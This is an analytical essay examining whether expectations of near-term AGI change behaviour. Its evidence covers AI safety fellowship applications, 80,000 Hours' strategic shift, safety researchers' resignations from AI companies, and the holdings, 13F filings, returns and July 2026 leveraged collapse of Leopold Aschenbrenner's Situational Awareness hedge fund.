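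MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) reports 2,203 applications and 126 offers for summer 2026, an acceptance rate of 5.7%. Applicants could choose more than one subject, and about three-quarters were interested in empirical research and a fifth in policy and strategy.

Applying to a fellowship is much easier than changing careers, and AI has made applying even easier. In a review of its selection process, MATS (2026) found signs that reviewers were marking down applications with AI-written text. Many people also apply to several fellowships, so adding up each fellowship's applicants would count these people more than once.

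The application figures also don't show when anyone expects AGI. One critic of Kidd's article claimed that half the fellows finishing a recent programme couldn't explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. Someone who had attended an early programme and a later one partly agreed. They said a few people in the later group seemed never to have thought about the risk, but most were very concerned, and a significant minority had apparently pre-ordered Yudkowsky and Soares's book on extinction from AI.

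MATS (2026) reports that it has 527 alumni and that 80% of those who finished before 2025 work in AI safety or security. In its review of selection, MATS warns that its alumni survey is voluntary and attracts successful alumni. If the 80% figure comes from that survey, the real share is probably lower.

Other fellowships are very unlikely to be doing as well. By one estimate, 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026, about twice as many as worked in the entire field in 2025. If 80% of them found jobs in it, the field would more than double in a year. Unless hiring has jumped, many fellows must be moving from one programme to another or leaving the field.

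Employers have the greatest shortage of experienced researchers who can work independently and supervise others. People who expect AGI soon have good reason to skip a doctorate and start work immediately, but they may then lack the experience required for the jobs they want.

### 80,000 Hours' bet on AGI

In March 2025 the career advice charity 80,000 Hours announced that it would concentrate on helping people work on AGI. It has tied its decisions to a date more openly than most individuals have. Many effective altruists consult it, and 59% of respondents to the 2024 Effective Altruism Survey said it was important in getting them involved.

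80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) explains the charity's new focus. Staff thought it plausible that leading AI companies would develop AGI by 2030, much sooner than most staff would have predicted five years earlier. They also saw a chance to influence AGI before laws and norms were settled. The charity had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, so what changed was mainly its view of how soon AGI might arrive.

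"Plausible" can mean much less than 50%, so the announcement doesn't quite commit the charity to a short timeline. The charity could justify the change without one, because someone who sees a 20% chance of AGI by 2030 and thinks early work could prevent a catastrophe might put most of their effort into that possibility. The charity called the decision a bet that might not succeed.

Because of the bet, its staff largely stopped writing about subjects that wouldn't help AGI go well and stopped investigating careers in other fields, though they kept the old articles online. The job board still listed other jobs, but they had to meet a higher bar.

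The charity's earlier decision to restart a service that finds candidates for employers is even better evidence of belief affecting behaviour. It had paused the service in 2021 and restarted it in 2023, partly because staff had come to think transformative AI was more likely to arrive soon, which made work with quicker results more appealing (80,000 Hours, 2025). By mid-2025 the service had run 491 searches, and the charity knew of 24 people whom those searches had helped to get jobs.

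The charity also went ahead with a traditionally published career guide, due out in May 2026. Books are slow to have any effect, but most of this one was already written and the charity had a publishing deal.

A forum user, untanglerfish, suggested that the charity commit in advance to restoring its old focus if AI investment fell below some amount or models failed a chosen benchmark by 2030. This would make the new strategy much easier to judge. In its announcement, the charity said only that it planned to identify signs that the strategy was going wrong, and it didn't name any.

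It is hard to tell what readers did in response. Applications for the charity's one-to-one advice rose from 909 in 2020 to 9,444 in 2024, but this growth came before the announcement. Applications more than doubled in both 2021 and 2022 but grew by only 19% in 2024, even though forecasters expected AGI sooner by then. The charity also spent $4.8 million on advertising from 2023 to mid-2025, which probably increased applications more than any change in AGI timelines did.

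80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* (2026) reports that a survey of 91 organisations found about 181 new placements through the charity's job board. Among the 45 organisations with usable answers, applicants from the board made up about a fifth of the top candidates. The board was also sending more weak candidates than in 2024, perhaps because more people were trying to enter the field before they were ready, or because applying had become easier. The placements weren't all in AI, and the charity didn't report how many of the people placed had changed direction because they expected AGI.

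In a podcast hosted by Qureshi (2026), Benjamin Todd, who wrote the charity's career guide, describes scenarios ranging from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades. He argues that not everyone should bet on the shortest timeline. A senior government official can influence AI policy immediately, but a new graduate may have more influence after several years of training, if AGI takes that long. A graduate who starts a doctorate may therefore be following sensible advice from people who take AGI by 2029 seriously.

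### Earning while people still pay for labour

There is much less evidence of people rushing to earn before AI takes their jobs. In a survey of effective altruists, the share who said their main career strategy was "earning to give" (taking a well-paid job in order to donate) rose from 10.2% in 2022 to 15% in 2024. But about 40% fewer people took the survey in 2024. If a similar proportion answered the question both times, the number of respondents who gave that answer fell by more than a tenth.

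The survey had no question about whether AGI had influenced the choice. A simpler explanation is that donations seemed more necessary after effective altruist organisations lost a major source of money in the November 2022 collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The respondents were also older than in 2022, and fewer were students.

*Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* (Ballan, 2025) reports that about 70% of respondents in 2024 rated the risks from AI as a top or near-top priority, and that the average rating of these risks had risen steadily since the survey first included them. But about as many respondents gave global health and poverty a similar rating. People can also prioritize the risks from AI because they think it is dangerous, without expecting AGI soon.

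Forbes also found students who had left university to start AI companies, another way to earn quickly. But ambitious students were dropping out to start technology companies decades before anyone worried that AGI would arrive by 2030.

### Resignations from AI companies

In July 2023 OpenAI set up the Superalignment team to work out within four years how to control AI much more intelligent than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team.

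The table lists some of the best-known departures since then, with the reasons people gave publicly.

| Person and former role | Left | Main published reason | Next work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI chief scientist | May 2024 | A new project that mattered to him personally | Co-founded Safe Superintelligence, an AI company |
| Jan Leike, co-head of Superalignment at OpenAI | May 2024 | Safety was losing out to products, and his team lacked computing power | Safety research at Anthropic |
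| John Schulman, OpenAI co-founder | August 2024 | To concentrate on alignment and do hands-on research | Anthropic, then Thinking Machines Lab |
| Miles Brundage, OpenAI adviser on readiness for AGI | October 2024 | Freedom to publish and more independence | Founded AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes auditing of AI companies |
| Steven Adler, OpenAI safety researcher | Late 2024 | Alarm at the pace of AI development | Independent writing about AI safety |
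| Mrinank Sharma, head of safeguards research at Anthropic | February 2026 | Several connected global crises, and the difficulty of acting on one's values | Planned to study poetry |
| Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI researcher | February 2026 | Advertising in ChatGPT | Academic fellowship at Harvard |

Adler came closest to giving a timeline as his reason for leaving. In January 2025 he wrote on X that the pace of AI development terrified him, and that when he thought about where to raise a family or how much to save for retirement, he wondered whether humanity would make it that far. He gave no date, but he is one of the few people to have linked their fears about AI to both their career and their savings.

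Leike's complaint was mainly about management. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders for some time about the company's priorities, and that his team had struggled to get computing power. He also thought the world was long overdue in getting serious about AGI. That urgency may have made the disagreement harder to accept, but someone who expected AGI in 2045 could have resigned for the same reasons.

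Schulman denied that OpenAI had failed to support alignment research. Brundage thought neither OpenAI nor any other leading company was ready for AGI, but he left largely because he wanted to publish without the company's constraints. Sharma warned that the world was in peril from AI and other threats. Hitzig objected to advertising, an objection that would have made sense at any technology company.

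William Saunders, another former member of the Superalignment team, resigned in February 2024 because he no longer trusted OpenAI to make responsible decisions about AGI. That September, he told a US Senate subcommittee that AGI could arrive in as little as three years. He gave this forecast seven months after leaving, so it may not reflect what he expected when he resigned. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024, before he went into finance, so his departure doesn't count as a resignation.

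Kokotajlo told Fortune in August 2024 that departures had reduced OpenAI's staff working on AGI safety from about 30 to about 16. If he was right, nearly half had left within several months, which is far above OpenAI's normal rate. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers through public profiles, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI kept 67% of its staff for two years, which implies that about 18% left each year. Anthropic kept 80% over two years.

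The two measures aren't strictly comparable. Kokotajlo was a critic of the company, and he was counting a small group with no official boundary. SignalFire's figures cover all kinds of employees, and some people update their profiles late or never. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that something was driving safety staff in particular out of OpenAI. In their published reasons for leaving, they cited distrust of the company much more often than a new forecast.

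Expecting AGI soon doesn't predict resignation. Someone who expects it in three years might stay at OpenAI because they couldn't gain influence elsewhere in time, or leave because they don't want to spend those years on an argument they are losing.

### Pay, prestige and the case for joining

Pay and prestige could explain many of the moves into AI safety. MATS fellows in early 2027 will receive $6,400 a month plus housing, meals and travel, according to MATS (2026). That is a large pay rise for most students but a large cut for an experienced software engineer. Even those who take a cut may hope the fellowship leads to a much better-paid job at an AI company.

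A safety job at a leading AI company is the hardest case to interpret. One commenter on Kidd's article argued that the big AI companies now hold most of the prestige in the San Francisco Bay Area, and that ordinary machine-learning engineers want to work there too. An Anthropic safety researcher may have joined to prevent a catastrophe, to get rich or to work with famous colleagues, and the choice of job doesn't show which.

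The motives of people who chose lower pay are easier to infer. Brundage, Adler and Kokotajlo all left OpenAI for nonprofit or independent work, which almost certainly paid less and offered no shares in OpenAI, whose value more than tripled between late 2024 and October 2025. Resigning publicly may have gained them an audience, but that would be worth much less than OpenAI shares to someone motivated by money.

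Leike and Schulman each left one very well-paying company for another, and neither has published what he earned. Anthropic's valuation has grown so much since spring 2025 that safety researchers who had joined by then and stayed have probably become rich. They must have known this was possible, though they couldn't have counted on it.

Leike said he joined Anthropic to continue the Superalignment team's mission. The general argument for joining an AI company is that safety researchers need access to the most capable models and to the people who decide how to train them. This argument gets stronger as timelines shorten, because if AGI is three years away, the company that will build it probably already exists, and a new research institute may not have time to become useful.

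A commenter on Kidd's article defended even the kind of routine safety work that AI companies pay for. The commenter argued that training models to lie less and to stop ignoring security rules could give people more chances to catch dangerous behaviour early, and more time to use mostly trustworthy AI for safety research. The commenter thought this was especially true if AI improves gradually, since those chances may never come if it improves very suddenly.

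Critics reply that safety staff also help their employer build AGI faster. One person who helped with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's recruitment workshops between 2018 and 2020 described their most obvious effect on a participant. The participant arrived with little interest in AI safety, decided to work on it, and within months left a job outside machine learning to make OpenAI's models more capable. The participant was still doing that in 2025.

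Anthropic's listing will soon provide a better test of motives, because many of its safety researchers will be able to sell enough shares to retire once the lock-up ends in spring 2027. Any of them who stay won't need the salary, though they may still enjoy the status of working at a leading AI company. Researchers who leave to work on AI safety for a nonprofit will have given up both.

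## Situational Awareness LP: the forecast, the holdings and the growth to mid-2026

Leopold Aschenbrenner also worked on AI safety at OpenAI. He lost his job in April 2024, published a long forecast of AGI in June and opened a hedge fund based on it in September. The fund, Situational Awareness LP, is the best-documented case of someone investing in the expectation that AGI will arrive soon, because US law requires large investment managers to disclose some of their holdings every quarter.

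### The forecast and the man who made it

Aschenbrenner grew up in Germany and graduated at 19 from Columbia University, where he helped found the effective altruism group. In 2022 he worked for the Future Fund, the charitable foundation of FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried, and resigned when the exchange collapsed that November. He joined OpenAI's Superalignment team in 2023.

OpenAI said it dismissed Aschenbrenner for leaking internal information. In Patel's *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, a podcast interview from June 2024, he said the leak was a document about safety on the path to AGI that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment. He believed that a memo he had written about OpenAI's weak security was a major reason for the dismissal. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal, according to Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned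 a viral AI prophecy into profit*.

He said the only confidential information OpenAI identified in the document was a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. If so, he was writing about those dates in 2023, before he had a fund to promote. But he compared the line with the four-year horizon OpenAI had announced for its Superalignment team, so it may have reflected the company's planning as much as his own forecast.

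Like Kokotajlo, he turned down OpenAI equity. His first shares had not quite vested, but he told Patel that OpenAI still offered him close to $1 million of equity if he signed a non-disclosure agreement. He refused because he wanted to be free to speak.

His essay, *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead*, runs to 165 pages. It calls AGI by around 2027 "strikingly plausible", a phrase quoted in Syz Group's *The 25-year-old who bet on AI's infrastructure*. The forecast rests on counting orders of magnitude, or tenfold increases. As *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* explains, Aschenbrenner expected the computing power used to train the largest models to grow by half an order of magnitude a year, and more efficient algorithms to add another half. Together they make a tenfold increase each year. In the four years after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, that would come to

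$$10^{(0.5+0.5)\times 4} = 10{,}000$$

times as much effective computing power. He expected further gains from "unhobbling", meaning changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as reasoning step by step. GPT-2 had been like a preschooler and GPT-4 like a clever high-school student, he told Patel, and another jump of that size would come by 2027 or 2028. The result would be an AI that could join video calls, take on a project and come back with a draft, much like a colleague who works remotely.

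"Strikingly plausible" doesn't give a probability, and Aschenbrenner allowed for a later date. His best guess was that AGI would need a computing cluster drawing about 10 gigawatts, which he expected in 2028. He also said the fund would bet on AGI and superintelligence "before the decade is out". So it would be unfair to judge his investments as if they all depended on AGI arriving by the end of 2027.

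### Why someone expecting AGI would start a fund

Patel asked Aschenbrenner why he would start an investment firm if AGI was only a few years away. Aschenbrenner replied that "the screen doesn't go blank" when AGI arrives. He expected capital to matter a great deal in the decade afterwards, and thought an investor could make perhaps 100 times their money if markets came to expect AGI. He also wanted the independence to speak publicly and advise important people, which he thought employees of AI companies lacked.

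A friend had joked that the firm was a perfect hedge for him. If AGI came this decade, his intelligence would lose its market value, but he would already have turned it into financial capital. If it didn't, the firm would do badly, but he would still be clever and in his twenties. Someone who expects the falling-wages future would be likely to act this way. His wife, Avital Balwit, chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in June 2024, two years before they married, that the next five years might be the last in which she worked.

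The first backers were Patrick and John Collison, the brothers who founded the payments company Stripe, and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. They put in about $225 million, according to *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026), a breakdown on DaveManuel.com. Carl Shulman, an AI forecaster who had worked at Peter Thiel's hedge fund, Clarium Capital, became director of research.

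*Situational Awareness LP* (2026), a compilation of the firm's regulatory filings, dates the main fund's first sale to 1 November 2024. By March 2026 the main fund had raised $1.76 billion from 93 investors, and an offshore fund had raised another $24 million from two. The minimum investment was $5 million.

A spokesperson told Goldman that Aschenbrenner had put almost all of his net worth into the fund, but didn't name a sum. If true, this is one of the strongest commitments anyone with a short timeline has made. But he had been working only a few years and had turned down the OpenAI equity, so his own money was probably a very small part of the $225 million. Someone of 22 can also recover from losing their savings more easily than someone of 60. Hedge fund managers usually keep part of the profits on their clients' money without sharing the losses, so he could have become rich from the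 fund without investing anything himself.

PYMNTS's *Ex-OpenAI Prodigy Turns $1.5B Hedge Fund Into AI Bet*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that many of the fund's clients agreed to lock up their money for years. The exact terms don't seem to be public. A long lock-up suits a forecast that may come true later than predicted. Aschenbrenner told Patel that the fund had to be able to survive a year in which AI progress stalled. A lock-up stops clients from forcing the manager to sell in such a year by withdrawing their money, although lenders could still force a sale.

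### How the essay became a portfolio

Aschenbrenner thought of AI as an industrial process that would need enormous amounts of electricity. In the interview he estimated that the cluster used for GPT-4 drew about 10 megawatts. He expected the largest clusters to need ten times as much power every two years, reaching 1 gigawatt in 2026, 10 gigawatts in 2028 and 100 gigawatts in 2030, which is more than a fifth of US electricity production.

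If he was right, companies able to supply power or a place to plug in chips could charge a lot. The table matches the main parts of his forecast to the fund's investments. The dollar figures, from DaveManuel.com, are the value of the shares it held at the end of March 2026.

| What he expected | What the fund held |
|---|---|
| Electricity will be scarce | Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells that can power data centres without the grid: $879 million |
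| Computing power and places to house it will be scarce | CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips: $556 million; seven current or former bitcoin miners: $1.1 billion |
| AI will weaken many software companies | Short positions in enterprise software, size unknown |
| The leading AI developers will become extremely valuable | A private stake in Anthropic, about 20% of the portfolio by June 2026 |

Bitcoin miners fit a bet on AGI because they already had large buildings full of computers and contracts for the electricity to run them. *Why Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI hedge fund is betting big on power companies* (Goldman, 2026) describes how miners were converting these sites for AI customers. The fund's second-largest shareholding, $724 million in the data storage company SanDisk, also fits this bet, because AI companies need somewhere to keep their data.

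A short position is a bet that a share will fall. The investor borrows the share, sells it, and hopes to buy it back for less. AI World's *The big AI short that broke Situational Awareness* (2026) explains that the fund took short positions because it expected AI to reduce the profits of companies that charge a subscription for each employee who uses their software. Aschenbrenner had made a similar argument in 2024 about start-ups that build products on top of existing models. He thought these start-ups were betting that models would stagnate, since a much better model could make their products pointless.

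The investment in Anthropic departed from the fund's original plan. One investor recalled to Goldman that Aschenbrenner had chosen a hedge fund over a venture capital fund because AGI would affect the whole economy, and only the most liquid markets were big enough for the fund to take full advantage of it. Anthropic's shares are illiquid because the company is private, but owning part of a company that is trying to build AGI is a more direct bet on AGI than owning shares in a fuel-cell maker.

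### Reading a Form 13F

Most of the public evidence about these holdings comes from Form 13F, a quarterly filing that US law requires from managers with at least $100 million in certain securities. The SEC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Form 13F* (2026), from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, sets out what belongs on it. Managers list their US-traded shares and many of the options they have bought. They leave out short positions, options they have sold to others, and shares that trade only on foreign exchanges. Private holdings don't appear either. (Goldman's two articles describe all derivatives as hidden, which isn't quite right.)

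Two of the four parts of Aschenbrenner's strategy, the software shorts and Anthropic, are almost entirely absent from the filings. In March 2026 Goldman inferred from the filings that the fund was betting on power and computing capacity rather than on companies that build AI models, such as Anthropic. Three months later Anthropic was among the fund's largest and most profitable positions, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness soars past $20bn*, citing The Wall Street Journal. The only sign of the software shorts that DaveManuel.com identifies is a small bet against Infosys, an Indian IT services company. The fund also made a much larger bet against Oracle, which sells business software but also runs AI data centres, so the fund could have been betting against either business.

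The filing for March 2026 attracted more attention than any other, and many people misread it. It listed 42 positions with a total value of $13.68 billion. Adding up the individual lines gives:

| Type of holding | Listed value | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Put options (gain if the share falls) | $8.46 billion | 62% |
| Call options (gain if the share rises) | $1.36 billion | 10% |
| Shares | $3.86 billion | 28% |

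Managers have to list an option at its notional value, the value of the shares it refers to, rather than at what the option itself is worth. The fund had puts on 8,992,300 Nvidia shares, for example. At the end of March those shares traded at about $174.40, so the filing shows

$$8{,}992{,}300 \times \$174.40 \approx \$1.57\text{ billion}$$

The fund had spent far less than that. If each put had cost 5% of the share price, the whole Nvidia position would have cost $78 million, which is also the most the fund could have lost on it. The actual cost isn't public, because the form has no field for the price the fund paid, the price at which the option can be exercised or the date it expires.

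Taking out the puts leaves about $5.2 billion. That still overstates what the fund owned, because it includes $1.36 billion of calls at notional value. The shares came to less than $3.9 billion.

Yet headlines, such as Insider Monkey's *From Fired Researcher to $13.7 Billion King*, used the full total as the fund's size. The $13.68 billion doesn't measure the fund's assets, because it counts options at many times their likely cost and adds bets that shares will fall to bets that they will rise. It also leaves out Anthropic, other private stakes and foreign shares, so it isn't even an upper limit on the fund's assets.

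The same mistake distorts the fund's apparent growth. The listed total rose by $8.16 billion, or 148%, in the first quarter of 2026 because the fund opened $8.45 billion of new puts. Without the puts, the total fell slightly. DaveManuel.com warns that the total isn't the same as assets, but still wrongly attributes about a third of the rise to new money from investors and the rest to gains on investments.

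The puts were on Nvidia, Broadcom, AMD and other chip companies, as well as on a fund that holds the whole sector. Many investors took them as a sign that Aschenbrenner had turned against AI chip makers, though he may only have thought the shares had become too expensive. The puts may also have been a hedge. AI World describes Situational Awareness as betting on chips and memory, and Hedgeweek reports that a later letter to investors discussed its losses on Asian technology shares. If it already held Asian chip makers through shares that don't appear on the form, puts on American ones would have protected it against an industry-wide fall. The filing doesn't show whether Situational Awareness as a whole stood to gain or lose if chip shares fell.

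### Growth from 2024 to mid-2026

The next table gives the total from each filing, mostly as listed in Arkolith's *Situational Awareness LP*, and other sources' estimates of the fund's assets.

| Date of holdings | Total on Form 13F | Assets according to other sources |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | $255 million | |
| March 2025 | $1.0 billion | |
| June 2025 | $2.1 billion | More than $1.5 billion (October 2025) |
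| September 2025 | $4.1 billion | |
| December 2025 | $5.5 billion | |
| March 2026 | $13.7 billion | $9.3 billion before subtracting debts (filed April 2026) |
| June 2026 | $20.24 billion | More than $15 billion or $20 billion (June 2026); $45 billion (start of July) |

Options had inflated the totals from early on. Calls on the chip maker Intel made up about $459 million, or 45%, of the total in the March 2025 filing.

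The $9.3 billion comes from a different regulatory form, summarised in HedgeFundsList's *Situational Awareness Partners LP*. It is a gross figure, so it includes anything the fund had bought with borrowed money. Investors had put in about $1.8 billion by then. The rest must have come from investment gains and loans, but the form doesn't show how much came from each.

Estimates of the fund's assets from the summer of 2026 are hard to reconcile. In June, The Wall Street Journal's sources put them above $20 billion, while a research firm cited in Hedgeweek's *AI-focused managers deliver fastest asset growth in hedge fund industry history* (2026) put them above $15 billion. A few weeks later, NDTV's *He Was Called The "Nostradamus" Of AI, Then His Fund Lost Billions* gave a figure of $45 billion. The fund's reported gain for June would have raised $20 billion to only about $29 billion. New investors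 may have supplied part of the difference, or the larger figure may have included borrowed money.

The figure in the June 2026 filing is close to the Journal's estimate of assets, but the two measure different things. The filing was also out of date before most people could read it. Managers have 45 days after the end of a quarter to file, so the deadline was 14 August, but the fund had already sold its publicly traded shares on 30 July.

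### What the returns show

The fund made 47% after fees in the first half of 2025, while the S&P 500 index of large US companies returned about 6%, according to PYMNTS. In the first half of 2026 it made 439% after fees, according to a letter to investors that the Financial Times reviewed. Hedgeweek, citing the Journal, reports a gain of about 270% for the first five months of 2026 and more than 1,000% since launch.

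Together these figures imply that someone who invested at launch had roughly three times their original investment by the end of 2025 and about 16 times by the end of June 2026, just before the fund's heavy losses in July. Few clients can have done that well, because the original $225 million was only about an eighth of what investors had put in by March 2026, and those who joined later missed some of the gains. The fund reported the half-year returns itself, and the 2026 figure presumably depended in part on how it valued its stake in Anthropic, which was still a private company.

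Even so, these are extraordinary returns. Goldman Sachs' *At the Half* (2026), a review of the hedge fund industry, puts the average fund's gain in the first half of 2026 at 7%. Borrowing explains part of the gap, but Situational Awareness's holdings must still have done very well. A fund that invests three times its own capital needs its holdings to rise by about 146% to make 439%, ignoring interest and fees.

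They are much weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive. Bloom Energy sells more fuel cells when technology companies build more data centres, whether those companies expect AGI or expect to sell a lot of coding assistants. An investor who expected AGI in 2045, but thought spending on AI would surge in the meantime, could have bought the same shares and made the same profit. Goldman Sachs found that AI accounted for nearly 85% of the extra returns that hedge funds made by picking shares in the first half of 2026. Most of the managers who profited presumably had no view on whether AGI would arrive by 2027.

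Some of the fund's successes had even less to do with AGI. Its Intel calls looked like a good bet after the US government invested in the company and Nvidia then bought a $5 billion stake. Aschenbrenner may have expected Washington to support American chip making, since his essay treats AI as a matter of national security, but someone with no opinion about AGI could have expected that too.

The returns do support an earlier step in his argument. He said in 2024 that AI spending would grow much faster than investors expected, that the gains would spread from Nvidia to companies supplying memory and power, and that the order and timing of the bets would be critical. The fund bought SanDisk and Bloom Energy before their shares rose sharply, which suggests he understood something about where the money would go. DaveManuel.com reports a gain of more than 800% on SanDisk. But one fund's record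 over less than two years isn't enough to distinguish understanding from luck, and people would have heard much less about a similar fund that had picked the wrong suppliers.

A better test of belief in AGI would be an investment that pays off only if growth explodes, and not merely if data centres boom. Aschenbrenner described one to Patel. He saw a serious chance that interest rates would rise more than 10 percentage points above inflation before the end of the decade, and suggested that investors might be able to buy cheap insurance against it. At some point, he said, there would be a "big bond short". Nobody has reported whether the fund made this trade, and a bet on government bonds wouldn't appear on Form 13F.

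He did offer a test of his own, saying the firm wouldn't do very well if he was wrong about AGI and superintelligence arriving this decade. But by June 2026, with more than three years of the decade left, the fund had already made its investors a great deal of money. Investors can profit from a forecast long before anyone knows whether it is right, and they can lose money on one that later comes true, as many people who bought internet stocks in 1999 did.

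### Supporters and doubters

Graham Duncan, a veteran hedge fund investor, put his own money into the fund and became an adviser. He told Goldman that Aschenbrenner and Shulman reminded him of the few investors who foresaw the collapse of the US mortgage market before 2008. His main example was their reaction in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model and AI shares fell sharply. They had already been following DeepSeek, thought other investors were overreacting, and bought.

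Buying during a panic is better evidence of conviction than buying while prices are rising, because the buyer is trusting a forecast that most investors seem to be rejecting. However, the account comes from someone with money in the fund, and Duncan acknowledged that Aschenbrenner "could yet be proven wrong".

Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher and former roommate of Aschenbrenner's, sees the fund as a way of gaining influence. Douglas thinks Aschenbrenner wanted financiers to take him seriously and was showing his conviction by risking his own money. That fits what Aschenbrenner told Patel about wanting to advise important people. If Douglas is right, profit wasn't Aschenbrenner's only reason to start the fund, so its existence is only partial evidence of what he expected markets to do.

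Former OpenAI colleagues were more doubtful, though those who criticised Aschenbrenner to Goldman did so anonymously. One, who now runs a company, couldn't imagine trusting someone so young with no record of managing money, unless the fund had very strong governance. Even as its assets grew, the fund never had more than eight employees, four of whom worked on investments, according to The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not*. When Patel brought up Thiel's hedge fund, Aschenbrenner agreed that it had blown up and called this the case against his own plan, because a fund built on big ideas can be too theoretical. He said that not blowing up was "task number one and two".

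Other critics questioned his sincerity, including a former OpenAI researcher who argued that he had either stopped worrying much about extinction or was being disingenuous. But someone who fears extinction can still invest for the futures in which humanity survives, much as Jeff Kaufman saves for the ones in which a pension would matter. The criticism applies more strongly to the essay, in which he urged the United States to race ahead of China, because encouraging a race could change the odds of extinction as well as the fund's value.

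A former strategist in the effective altruism movement made the related objection that a fund this large supplies AI companies with capital. The objection is weaker for most of the listed shares, because a buyer on the stock market usually pays the previous owner rather than the company. Heavy buying can still push up the share price and make it easier for the company to raise money later. A private stake can finance a company directly if the investor buys new shares from it. The fund's stake in Anthropic was worth about $5 billion by late July 2026, but reports don't specify how much of the fund's money, if any, had gone to Anthropic itself.

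## The July 2026 losses and the rebuilding of the fund

Late in July 2026, when AI shares were already falling, Aschenbrenner told investors about the 439% gain and invited them to put in more money by 1 August. Within days, The Decoder reports, he had to sell nearly all the fund's publicly traded stocks to Citadel, Ken Griffin's much larger hedge fund, because his lenders wanted more collateral.

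### From falling shares to a forced sale

The fund had borrowed heavily from Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Bank of America through their prime brokerage units, which lend to hedge funds and hold the funds' investments as collateral. Some banks offered to lend it four to five times its own capital, according to NDTV. But Barclays turned the fund away because it had so much invested in one sector. Jefferies also refused, because of concerns about the fund's hedging, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*.

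In July investors began to doubt that the enormous spending on AI data centres would pay off. On 30 July, Faber (2026) reported in *Star AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner is unwinding trades after steep losses* that Nebius, SanDisk, Micron and CoreWeave had each fallen more than 35% that month. All four had been among the fund's largest holdings in March.

The fund's short positions added to its losses. It had bet against software companies, and their shares rose by about as much as its AI shares fell, according to The Free Press, an American news site. Short positions usually reduce losses in a general decline because the borrowed shares fall too. But both sides of this portfolio were a bet that AI companies would do well at the expense of software companies, so the fund lost money on both when investors lost confidence in AI.

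Loans then turned the losses into forced sales. Suppose a fund has $100 of its own, borrows $200 and buys $300 of shares. After a 10% fall, the shares are worth $270. The fund still owes $200, so it has $70 of its own, and its holdings have gone from three times its capital to nearly four. If the lender issues a margin call requiring the fund to return to three times, the fund has to sell $60 of shares, more than a fifth of what it holds. Large sales push the price down, which brings another margin call.

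Other investors made this worse. Some had studied the fund's regulatory filings to buy whatever it bought, so many people probably held the same shares and had reason to sell when it did. Rivals also worked out what the fund owned and sold those shares short, expecting that it would have to sell, according to *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026), which cites The Wall Street Journal. In his letter to investors, Aschenbrenner compared the result to a bank run. He took full responsibility but also partly blamed short sellers. They may well have deepened the losses, but they could force him to sell only because he had borrowed, since an investor with no loans can wait for prices to recover.

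By Wednesday 29 July the fund was trying to sell whatever it could. Three large trading firms, Citadel, Millennium and Jane Street, looked at the public portfolio. Aschenbrenner negotiated through the night, and Citadel bought most of it before the market opened on Thursday, for more than 10% below market value. He used the cash to repay the lenders. That day he told investors that the fund had no loans or short positions left and was down 67% for the month.

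Reports disagree about how much Citadel bought. Several say it bought all or nearly all of the fund's public portfolio. But *Wall Street's AI Wunderkind Lost 67% in One Month* (Duprey, 2026) reports that Aschenbrenner, in a later letter, put the late-July sales at about half of the fund's public long exposure, meaning its bets that shares would rise. The fund was worth about $10 billion afterwards, most of it in private companies, and it had no loans, so it can't have kept more than a few billion dollars of public shares. His figure is therefore plausible only if he was counting from what remained after weeks of earlier selling.

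### How much leverage the losses imply

If a fund's positions are worth $L$ times its capital, and they all lose a fraction $d$ of their value, the fund loses

$$\text{loss as a share of capital} = L \times d$$

If the fund's positions were worth three times its capital, it would lose 90% of that capital when they fell 30%. At four times, it would lose 120% and be unable to repay its lenders in full.

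Roytburg reports that the fund was "leveraged three to four times" and also that it borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of capital. These figures are inconsistent, because a fund that borrows that much has positions worth four to five times its capital. Stanciuc (2026), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund lost most of its value*, gives "roughly four-to-one", which could be the ratio of either positions or borrowing to capital.

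| Positions as a multiple of capital | Borrowed per $1 of capital | Loss after a 30% fall, selling nothing | Loss after a 30% fall, selling steadily to keep the multiple constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1 | 60% | 51% |
| 3 | $2 | 90% | 66% |
| 4 | $3 | 120% | 76% |
| 5 | $4 | 150% | 83% |

The fund lost 67%. If it sold nothing and its positions moved against it by 30%, those positions were only about 2.2 times its capital. With a 35% move, they were about 1.9 times its capital.

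The reports of higher leverage could still be right, partly because a fund that sells as prices fall has less at stake when they fall further. Its capital shrinks to roughly $(1-d)^L$ of what it was, as shown in the last column of the table. With positions worth three times its capital and a 30% fall in prices, it would lose 66%, almost exactly what the fund reported. This calculation leaves out the cost of selling in a hurry, which matters a great deal for a leveraged fund. If the fund sells all its positions at a 10% discount when they are still worth three times its capital, it loses 30% of its remaining capital to the discount alone.

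Private holdings could also explain the gap. A fund left with $10 billion after losing 67% must have started July with about $30 billion, so it lost about $20 billion. Reports from November suggest that roughly $8 billion of what remained was in Anthropic and other companies that were private in July. If those holdings kept their value, the fund began the month with $22 billion in public investments and lost about 91% of it. A 30% fall in those investments, with three times leverage, would cause a loss of about that size.

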